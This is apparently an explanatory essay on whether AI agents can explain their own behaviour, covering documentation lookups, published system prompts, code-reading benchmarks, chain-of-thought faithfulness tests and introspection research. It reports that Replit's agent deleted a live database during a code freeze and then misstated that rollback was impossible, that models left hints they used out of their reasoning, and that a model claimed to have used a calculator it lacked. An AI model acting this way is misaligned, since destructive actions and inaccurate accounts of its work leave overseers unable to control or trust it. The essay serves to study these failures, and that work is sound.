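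Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map* lists the documentation pages and their headings in a format meant for language models. A program regenerates the map automatically so that it matches the pages, but this doesn't ensure that the pages match Claude Code. The instruction that Willison found also leads only to documentation, which describes how Claude Code should behave. This lookup would miss a cause like the March 2026 bug that kept clearing Claude's old reasoning, because the documentation wouldn't reflect the bug until someone noticed it.

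Willison wishes ChatGPT and the Claude chat app would look up information about themselves in the same way. He finds language-model products infuriatingly bad at answering questions about themselves, which he attributes to training data that predates the latest version of the product. A model that answers without a lookup may never have read about the feature.

### An instruction that users found in Grok's prompt

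When a developer publishes the system prompt, users can look for the cause of a behaviour without asking the model. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that users found that Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone review, contained an instruction to ignore all such sources. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company. He said that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

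The instruction matched Grok's behaviour almost word for word, and xAI confirmed that it was in use. Without that confirmation, users would have had the published prompt but no proof that Grok was running on it. The prompt also didn't show who had added the line or why, so the public has only xAI's account of that.

Babuschkin said he was glad xAI was keeping the prompts open. Other developers' practices vary, sometimes from product to product. OpenAI has published the prompt for Codex, which is how readers learned of the ban on goblins. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read the code that assembles its prompt. But Willison had to intercept the prompt for Claude Code.

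A published prompt may also be only part of what the model receives. OpenClaw builds its prompt from the user's settings, the available tools, the user's instruction files and additions from the model's provider. Its developers keep sample prompts in the code repository, and an automatic check flags any prompt change made without updating the samples. The samples cover runs on Codex, but according to the documentation they are not exact copies of what OpenAI's model receives, because Codex can add its own files and memories after OpenClaw hands over the text.

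### Guessing what influenced a change

Users of coding agents also want to know why an agent changed a program in a particular way. *Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an interface for this called CopilotLens, built on Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent. When the agent finishes a task, a side panel lists each file it changed, with a short summary and a link to the new code. The developer can then ask for more detail about one change. An AI analysis compares that change with the rest of the codebase and links to the classes, functions or documents that "likely guided" the agent. It also names the coding conventions the agent followed and can suggest other ways to write the code.

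The influences are only "likely" because the analysis infers them after the event. Suppose the agent writes a date-formatting function that resembles one in the billing module. The panel might link to that module even if the agent never opened it and had learned the pattern in training. The developer can open the link and confirm the resemblance, but that doesn't establish influence. The execution trace would rule out influence if it showed that no text from the billing module reached the model during the run.

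Ye and colleagues describe CopilotLens but leave its evaluation to future work. So there is no evidence yet on whether its links identify real influences or whether developers who use it catch more mistakes.

### Software with one place for each behaviour

An agent that searches its own source will have trouble if the code for one behaviour is spread across many places. Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, argue that most software is like this. They call it "illegible", meaning that its code does not correspond directly to the behaviour people observe. Their test case is RealWorld, a benchmark for which programmers have built the same blogging site more than a hundred times. In the standard versions they examined, marking articles as favourites had no module of its own, and its code was in the module for articles, the module for users, or both.

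They propose building software from concepts and synchronizations. A concept is an independent service with a single purpose, such as checking passwords or storing comments, and it may not call other concepts or read their data. A synchronization is a rule that connects concepts, in the form "when these actions happen, where these conditions hold, then do this". One synchronization might delete a post when a moderator rejects it, and another might delete a post's comments whenever the post is deleted.

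As the program runs, it links each action to the actions that led to it and labels each link with the name of the synchronization responsible. If an author asks why a comment disappeared, the record leads to the rule about comments, then to the deletion of the post, then to the moderator. This record resembles MYCIN's history tree, but it covers an ordinary web application.

Meng and Jackson used the record to fix a bug. If someone registered with an unacceptable password and then tried again with a good one, the site reported that the user already existed. The researchers looked up the failed request, followed the links to the synchronizations involved, and gave only those to a language model. The model found that the program created the user before checking the password. The repair changed one synchronization, added two, and left the rest of the registration process unchanged.

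The evidence for the approach is thin so far. Meng and Jackson wrote one version of the site by hand, and it passed the benchmark's tests. They then generated a second with a language model, which produced almost all the concepts at the first attempt but needed several rounds for the synchronizations. They have not yet compared their version systematically with the others. They also concede that splitting behaviour into so many small rules makes it harder to see a whole series of actions at a glance.

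Nobody in the study built an agent this way, but an agent's harness seems a good candidate for the approach. A developer could write the rule that blocked the payroll spreadsheet as one synchronization, and its name would appear in the log. The approach wouldn't help with a tendency the model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

### The right page for the wrong version

OpenClaw's documentation shows how a lookup can go wrong. The copy of the system-prompt page packaged with version 2026.5.7 says that the prompt includes the user's local time. A later copy on the project's website says that the prompt includes only the time zone, and that the agent gets the time from a separate tool. If someone running version 2026.5.7 asks the agent how it knows the time, and the agent reads the website, it will describe a mechanism that this version may not use. A third copy, at another OpenClaw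 web address, also says that the prompt includes only the time zone, but like the packaged copy it mentions only a path to the documentation and not the source.

A documentation page may be correct for a version other than the one the user has installed. Documentation that comes with the program is safer because it at least dates from the same release. A page fetched from the web, as in Willison's session, usually describes the newest release, which the user may not have. Source code on GitHub poses the same problem unless the agent opens the release the user installed.

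### How well models read and cite code

Even with the right version, a model can misread the file. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much access to code improves a model's answers. Four models answered 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects under three conditions: without the project's files, with its code but no comments or documentation, and with everything. Another language model gave each answer up to 5 points apiece for accuracy, completeness and specificity, which were combined into a score between 0 and 1.

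The average score was 0.50 without the files and 0.86 with the code alone. Adding documentation raised it by less than 0.01, as Zhang and colleagues had intended, because they had limited these questions to ones the code could answer. On another 100 questions that they wrote to depend on documentation, the average rose from 0.63 without the files to 0.86 with the code and 0.93 with all the files. Most of the last gain was in completeness, because documentation supplied design reasons, warnings and exceptions that the code left out. Clancey and Swartout had found the same gap in the rules and code of the expert systems.

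Specific answers can still be wrong. With access to code, every model scored at least 4.78 out of 5 for specificity, which means it named particular files and functions. Accuracy was lower, between 4.13 and 4.33 on the documentation questions when models had the code alone. With no files at all, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 4.05 for specificity on those questions, but 3.05 for accuracy. A file name in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the model opened the file, and the log of tool calls is much better evidence.

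These scores are rough. Zhang and colleagues used a single language model as judge and had no people check its ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference answers and was also one of the models tested, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did just as well with the code alone. The projects are also famous, so the models' training data probably covered them. Training data would be less likely to cover a harness that changes every week.

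Studies conflict on how well models answer questions about where something is in the code. *SWE-QA* (2025) found these questions among the harder types, but models in *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) scored consistently well on them. *SWE-QA-Pro* also found higher and steadier scores for projects whose code is explicit and keeps related things together. Its questions about programs driven by configuration, as agent harnesses often are, required models to follow effects across several files and work out what happens at runtime. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on 1,318 questions that developers had asked about 134 Java projects. The models were only moderately accurate, but did better when they also received information about how parts of the code depend on one another.

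Whether a model cites the right code is a separate question from whether its answer is right. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 111 code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Each model could explore the project as it stood at that change, then had to decide whether the change was dangerous and cite the lines that supported its conclusion. Li and colleagues compared the citations with relevant passages that a person had checked, and recorded everything the models opened.

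All the models opened far more of the relevant code than they cited in their reports. GPT-5.5 cited the highest share, 36%, but had viewed 73%. Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86% and cited 13%.

Many of the citations also pointed to the right file but the wrong part of it. Li and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the cited code that is relevant and *R* is the share of the relevant code that the model cites. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 when they counted only whether the model had named the right files, but from 0.10 to 0.37 when they looked at the passages inside those files. A reader who follows a correct link to a 2,000-line file may still have to search most of it for the relevant passage.

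The models were worst at citing definitions or settings elsewhere in the project that the changed code depended on. On average, they cited and correctly labelled 12% of this material, compared with 41% of the code that introduced the flaw. The gap remained when Li and colleagues ignored the labels, with figures of 24% and 62%. This is discouraging for self-documentation because the explanation of a behaviour is often in a setting far from the code that uses it, like the character limit in the MEMORY.md example.

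Citing a low share of the relevant passages isn't always a fault, since a reader may need only two good ones out of five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 helped propose the relevant passages, which may have favoured them when Li and colleagues tested them. Still, a correct conclusion did not guarantee good evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 75% of the changes correctly but cited only 14% of the relevant code.

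All these benchmarks use other people's programs, so none tests an agent on its own harness. But the tasks are similar enough that an agent probably makes the same kinds of mistakes about itself, though newer models may make fewer.

### A true statement about the wrong cause

An agent can find the right file, read it correctly and still give the wrong explanation. In the MEMORY.md example, OpenClaw may have shortened the file, but if the note that the agent missed was in the part that reached the model, the shortening didn't cause the mistake. The user can check this by looking for the note in the shortened text.

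The file on disk may also differ from what the model received. OpenClaw copies a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, into the prompt, but a user can install a small program that substitutes another personality during this step. If someone then asks the agent why it is rude, it may open SOUL.md and quote a line about being blunt, even though that line was not in its prompt. Only a record of the text sent to the model would show which personality it was given.

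Some behaviour has no corresponding code. Steinberger describes an early prototype of OpenClaw that passed WhatsApp messages to Claude Code and could handle text and images. He once sent it a voice message without thinking, and it replied, although he had never written any support for audio. The agent explained that it had received a file with no extension, identified the format from the start of the file, converted it, found an OpenAI API key and sent the audio to OpenAI for transcription.

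Someone who read the prototype's source code to see whether it could handle voice messages would have concluded that it couldn't. The code gave the model general tools, and the idea of combining them this way came from the model's training. A log of the commands would show how the agent transcribed the message, and could be used to check the account it gave Steinberger. Neither the log nor the source would explain why the model chose those steps instead of replying that it couldn't open the file.

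### Reading the code and rewriting it

OpenClaw's agent can also change the software that it reads. Steinberger says that a user who dislikes something can ask for a change, and the agent modifies its own code. He says that this ability was largely unplanned and came about because he was already using the agent to build and debug itself. He also says that it led many people who had never written software before to propose changes, though he admits that their inexperience shows.

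OpenClaw puts some limits on this. Its prompt explains how to change one setting or replace the whole configuration, and tells the agent to update the program only if the user explicitly asks. The tool for these changes is available only to the owner, and it blocks changes to two settings that govern how the agent runs commands on the computer, even under their older names. This block is stronger than the instruction about updates, because OpenClaw's documentation describes safety guardrails in the prompt as "advisory" and recommends tool policies, approvals and sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment) for enforcement. But the block applies only to that tool, so an agent with broad permission to run commands might be able to edit the same settings another way.

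An assistant doesn't need the power to change anything in order to explain a behaviour. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design for software that adjusts itself as a loop of four functions: monitoring, analysing, planning and executing a change. Answering a question about a behaviour needs only the first two. The agents in Code-QA-Bench could read files, list folders and search the code, but couldn't change anything, and they still averaged 0.86.

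Combining the two permissions is attractive because a user who asks why something is broken usually wants it fixed. It is also a security risk, because anyone who can influence what the agent reads may be able to influence what it rewrites. The agent's changes can also destroy the evidence for its explanation. Suppose the agent finds that the 12,000-character limit cut off the user's notes, raises the limit to 20,000 and reports that it has solved the problem. A user who then checks the configuration will find a limit that would not have cut off the notes.

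A developer can avoid this by giving the agent a read-only copy of the exact version that is running and sending any changes through a separate program that saves the old version first. The user can then check the explanation against the old file even after the agent has fixed the problem.

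## When a language model says why it did something, is that evidence of how it did it?

A language model will explain its behaviour whether or not it has looked anything up. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the data and, by his account in LatestLY, that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then recovered the data.

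Replit's public documentation had the correct answer. The passage, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes later changes to the database. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and there is no particular reason to expect Anthropic's models to contain information about how Replit's backups work. Without the documentation, the agent was probably guessing, and it is plausible to guess that a deletion can't be undone.

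Lemkin also asked the agent why it had done it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. Masad confirmed the deletion, and the claim about the rollback turned out to be false. Lemkin didn't publish the whole conversation, but even a full log would contain only commands and text, so nobody could check whether the agent had panicked.

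A month later X briefly suspended Grok's account, and users asked Grok why. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists some of the answers. Grok said it was suspended for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It also blamed technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct, and users who had flagged wrong answers. In a post that Gizmodo reproduces, it denied that it had been suspended. When asked again, it called the reason unclear and referred to claims that "Grok itself" had made in deleted posts, according to The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025).

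Elon Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. X published no official explanation, so the public can't tell which of the answers, if any, was right. Grok was poorly placed to explain the suspension, because X imposed it and any record of the reason would be in X's files.

In one answer, Grok told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters to make it "more engaging" and less "politically correct". Both phrases resemble lines in its prompt that xAI had publicly blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies that month, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok may have applied this well-known explanation of the July incident to a different one.

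### Running the model a second time

When a user asks an assistant why it did something, the model generates a reply the same way it would for any other question. Its training data contains many explanations that follow such questions, so the reply usually reads like an explanation. Nothing in this process makes the model retrace the calculation behind its first answer.

A language model can apologise for something it never did. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a blogger started a new conversation by complaining that ChatGPT had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive of a start-up a month earlier. ChatGPT apologised, although the earlier conversation had never happened and there was no log of it to consult.

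*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) makes the general argument that a model's explanation of its output has no connection to the mechanism that produced it. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model simply runs again to write the explanation. To describe the mechanism, the explanation would have to refer to whatever produced the output, such as the training data, the weights or the activations (the temporary values that a network computes as it processes a text). If the model can't draw on that information while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar argues that this is still true when one prompt asks for both the output and the explanation, although the request may well improve the output. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain.

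The argument depends heavily on that "if". As a language model writes each new token, it can use activations it computed for earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. Some trace of how *O* came about may therefore be available while the model writes *E*, so Sarkar goes too far in calling it theoretically impossible for *E* to reflect the process. But the model may not use the trace, and ordinary training doesn't specifically reward it for doing so. The argument still supports the weaker claim that nothing guarantees *E* draws on whatever produced *O*. We need experiments to find out whether it does in a given case.

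Sarkar illustrates the harm with the case of the New York lawyers who submitted a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have exposed the mistake. An employee who asks an agent why it refused to send a file also needs a source to check that is independent of the agent.

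### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation than anything the model writes afterwards, because it is part of the input the model uses to produce its answer and so can affect that answer. It may still leave out other things that affected the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A. The models shifted towards A on new questions and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the pattern.

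Later experiments mostly use an explicit hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a typical design:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question, for instance with B.
2. The researchers pick a different option at random, say D. They ask the question again with an added line, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
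4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Only the added line changed, so apart from some random variation in the model's answers, it caused the switch. The researchers therefore know that a complete explanation should mention that line.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a much higher overall rate across 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 answers it had influenced (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

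Newer models may disclose more, but that can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8% in the second, almost twice its earlier figure. The choice of questions, hints and judging method probably matters too. *Lie to Me* used another language model as its main judge and also reports results from a second procedure, which raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%. These percentages therefore depend on how a model is tested as well as on the model itself.

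Even at the higher rate, a hint influenced 3,115 answers without being acknowledged in the reasoning. If an agent's explanation mentions a line in its prompt, that is decent evidence that the line played some part, but the user can't conclude much when a line isn't mentioned, because explanations often leave out real influences.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model consider D more seriously, and it then finds a decisive argument for D. The chain of thought leaves out the opinion's influence, but the argument it contains may still have led to the answer. The test can also err in the other direction, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The experiments used three small models with 3 to 8 billion weights, so it isn't clear how far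 the results apply to larger ones.

That is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, but it is less reassuring for a user who wants to know what caused a behaviour. In the experiment, deleting the line about the professor would have changed the behaviour, and a chain of thought that omits that line doesn't help the user find it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's words with its answers, but researchers can also compare the words with the calculation inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. They then drew a graph of the internal features that had contributed to the answer, including one that stood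 for Texas. Features are patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

The graph was still only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This applies the counterfactual test for the source of a behaviour to the model's activations rather than to a file.

In the same project, researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and the tens add to 9.

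The explanation describes a correct way to add, but it isn't the method the researchers found in the network. The model presumably learned to describe addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add by predicting the results of sums. Nothing in its training required the description to match the calculation. MYCIN's English could hardly diverge from its rules in this way, because the program produced the English from the rule it ran.

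In another example from the project, the model's written working was more accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was taking the root and, as far as the researchers could tell, did so. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and seems to have guessed. When a user had suggested an answer to a problem like this, the model worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A log of tool calls would show that the model hadn't used a calculator, but the backwards reasoning would be much harder to detect without examining the model's internal computation.

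These findings come from a handful of prompts and one small model, so they don't establish how often explanations go wrong. Šekrst and Geld point out that the graph describes a replacement model, which the researchers trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. The check still counts as evidence because the original model itself answered Sacramento. But each graph takes a lot of human effort, and a model in daily use answers far more questions than anyone could trace.

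Anthropic has since developed a method that uses fewer resources, the natural language autoencoder. One modified copy of a model turns an activation into an English description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. Šekrst and Geld object that success shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. They see the same problem when people treat a chain of thought as a report on the process it accompanies.

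In one test, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated an answer it had given earlier. According to the autoencoder's description, the model was using a cached answer. This gave the researchers a good lead, but it became evidence only when an attribution graph (the kind used in the Dallas example) confirmed it.

### A reset button that resets nothing

Agents also make statements about their own condition, such as "I'm confident" or "I'm stuck". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such statements stay stable when only the wording around the model changes. He asked four models to submit data that would pass a check, but the task was impossible because a program rejected every submission for a new reason. At each tool call, the model had to describe its state in a word or two and rate how aversive it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum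 distress).

In half of the first 80 runs, the model also had a tool called `reset_state`. Its description recommended it for "elevated processing strain" and promised that it would clear internal caches and return the system to a neutral state. In fact it did nothing but return a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the extra tool was `check_status`, which returned a message that all services were running normally. Szeider compared the rating at each use of these tools with the rating at the next call:

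| Model | Average change after the reset tool | Average change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across the four models, the reset tool lowered ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although no run succeeded. Szeider then kept the tool's description but replaced its soothing reply with a plainer one. Ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description was enough to produce the effect.

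He also told the models that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic and that they should report only on the success of their submissions. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the tool. Opus stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test, but the evidence for GPT-5.1 is weaker than this suggests, because its ratings did not drop significantly more after the reset tool than after the status tool. Timing may also explain some of the drops, since the reset tool was described as something to use when strain was high, and high ratings may tend to fall on their own. Szeider answers that models also chose when to use the status tool, but that tool's description didn't mention strain. The ratings over whole sessions are better evidence. Grok's rose by 1.26 points in runs with the reset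 tool and by 2.78 in runs with the status tool, though for Gemini the difference was slight.

The models also had no way of knowing that the tool did nothing. If a program reports that it has cleared a cache, it is normally sensible to believe it. Szeider allows that the description may have changed the model's internal state, which the model then reported faithfully, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. His data don't show whether this happened or the report merely fit the description. Either way, the rating is poor evidence of how the task is going.

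The experiment concerns ratings of a state, so it bears only indirectly on explanations of actions. But it exposes a practical weakness, because whoever writes a tool's description may be able to change what an agent reports about itself. Szeider suggests that developers test for this before relying on an agent's stated confidence. They could add a meaningless message such as "calibration complete" and see whether the confidence goes up.

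### People and their stockings

Psychologists had found a similar gap in people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes what. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

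Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials they used sleight of hand to switch the photographs. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they usually justified a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the wrong face had. The example of ChatGPT and the giraffe seems similar.

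In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. Many of the experiments put each participant in only one of two conditions. Participants couldn't see what they would have done in the other condition, so it was unfair to expect them to report the difference. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have any.

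Their objection applies well to the hint tests. The researchers see the model's answers with and without the hint, but in the hinted run the model is given only one version of the question. It has no record that it would otherwise have answered B. Its failure to mention the hint is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks access to its own reasoning than the percentages suggest. The objection doesn't apply to the model's explanation of 36 + 59, however. There the model incorrectly described the steps of a single calculation, and no comparison between conditions was involved.

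A false explanation, by itself, is not evidence of an intention to deceive, in people or in models. The shoppers weren't lying about the stockings. The same caution applies to Lemkin's accusation that the agent lied, and to his claim, quoted in Fortune, that all AIs lie.

### What a self-report can support

Self-reports still have some value as evidence. Replit's agent accurately reported the deletion, and in *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged the hint in most of the answers it influenced. Szeider cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can judge to some extent whether they know something.

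Anthropic traced part of the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to say it can't answer a question. The features that produce this response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model says it can't name a paper by an obscure researcher, that is reasonable evidence that it doesn't recognise the name. But a familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model can't answer correctly. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

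Sarkar also sees a use for exoplanations, as long as nobody mistakes them for accounts of how the model produced its answer. If an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mainly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right. The model can explain that, and the user can test the explanation on a few cells. The same goes for a mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid regardless of how the model arrived at it. Sarkar suggests that an assistant should warn users that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

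On its own, then, a self-report establishes that the model produced this text in response to this input, and it gives the user a hypothesis. What else the user needs depends on what the statement is about:

| What the agent says | What could check it |
|---|---|
| "I deleted the database." | The log of commands and the state of the database |
| "A rollback is impossible." | The documentation, or an attempt on a copy |
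| "My instructions forbid sending personal data." | The logged copy of the system prompt |
| "That instruction is why I refused." | Repeated runs with the instruction removed |
| "I carried the one." | Tracing of the network's internal calculation |
| "I panicked." | Nothing a user has access to, and it isn't clear what would count as a check |

A good way to use a self-report is to turn it into a prediction. If the office agent says it refused to send the payroll spreadsheet because the file contains salaries, it should send the same file without the salary column. An administrator can try both versions several times, with a test address in place of the accountant's. If the agent sends the file only when the column is missing, the explanation was useful, however the model produced it. But this wouldn't show that the model had observed anything about itself, because a colleague who knew that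 such agents tend to be careful with salaries could have made the same prediction.

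## Can a model be trained to report its own internal computation?

When a behaviour comes from the weights, there is no line of code to cite, so an accurate report from the model itself would be useful. Several research groups have tried to produce such reports by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuned models answer certain questions about themselves more accurately, but it is harder to show that their answers draw on information an outsider lacks. An outsider can sometimes predict a model's behaviour too, as when a colleague can predict that an office agent will hold back salary data without having looked inside it.

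### What would count as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a self-report to count as introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which means the report has to depend on the model's internal state in a way that someone who saw only the input couldn't match. If a model reads an angry email and reports that it is representing anger, that isn't enough, because anyone who read the email could say the same.

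The other condition is second-order computation, which is computation about the process that produced the behaviour. Singh and colleagues compare it to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. MYCIN was reflective in roughly this sense, because its explanation routines read the rules it ran. Every language model uses its activations, but it is an open question whether any model also represents them as its own states.

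A model can have privileged access without second-order computation, through what *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) calls self-simulation. Suppose someone asks a model for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". The model may work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then answer "u". An outsider who doesn't know which mountain the model would pick can't work out the answer. But finding the second letter of "Fuji" is ordinary spelling, which the model can do without representing anything about its own processing.

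Philosophers disagree about what introspection is, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts require much less. Privileged access matters to someone who wants to know why an agent refused to send a file, because without it an outside observer could explain the refusal just as well. Second-order computation matters more when a question goes beyond the cases researchers have checked. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be right in every test where tampering enlarges the activations, but give a false alarm when something else enlarges them.

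### Predicting one's own output

Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, or whether a choice would favour wealth. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that weren't in the training set. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4%.

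The researchers also tested for privileged access by fine-tuning a second model on the first model's behaviour, with the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

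Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour still matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had learned about itself earlier.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a doubt about comparisons of this kind. A model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. If Llama is likely to produce "Fuji" when it completes a sentence, it is probably also likely to produce "Fuji" when it guesses how a sentence would end. Testing both directions rules out the possibility that one model is just the better predictor, but it doesn't rule out an advantage that comes from these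 differences.

The failures are more informative about how useful the ability is. Models couldn't beat the guessing baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their response. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model can hardly simulate a whole story before it writes the first word. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. This question is the closest of these to what a user of self-documentation would ask, since it concerns what influences the model.

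Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone can find out what a model would output by running it.

### Macbeth buys a condo

Predicting an output doesn't explain it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how much weight they gave to each consideration in a decision. They invented 100 customers, often with names from literature, and gave each one something to choose. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each customer the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The customer preferred the option with the higher score,

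*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per customer, without showing them the weights. They then had each model make new choices and used statistics to estimate the weights it was actually applying. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices.

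The reports correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the fine-tuning scored 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models correct reports for half of the customers as further training examples and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on new customers whose preferences nobody had trained into them:

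| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
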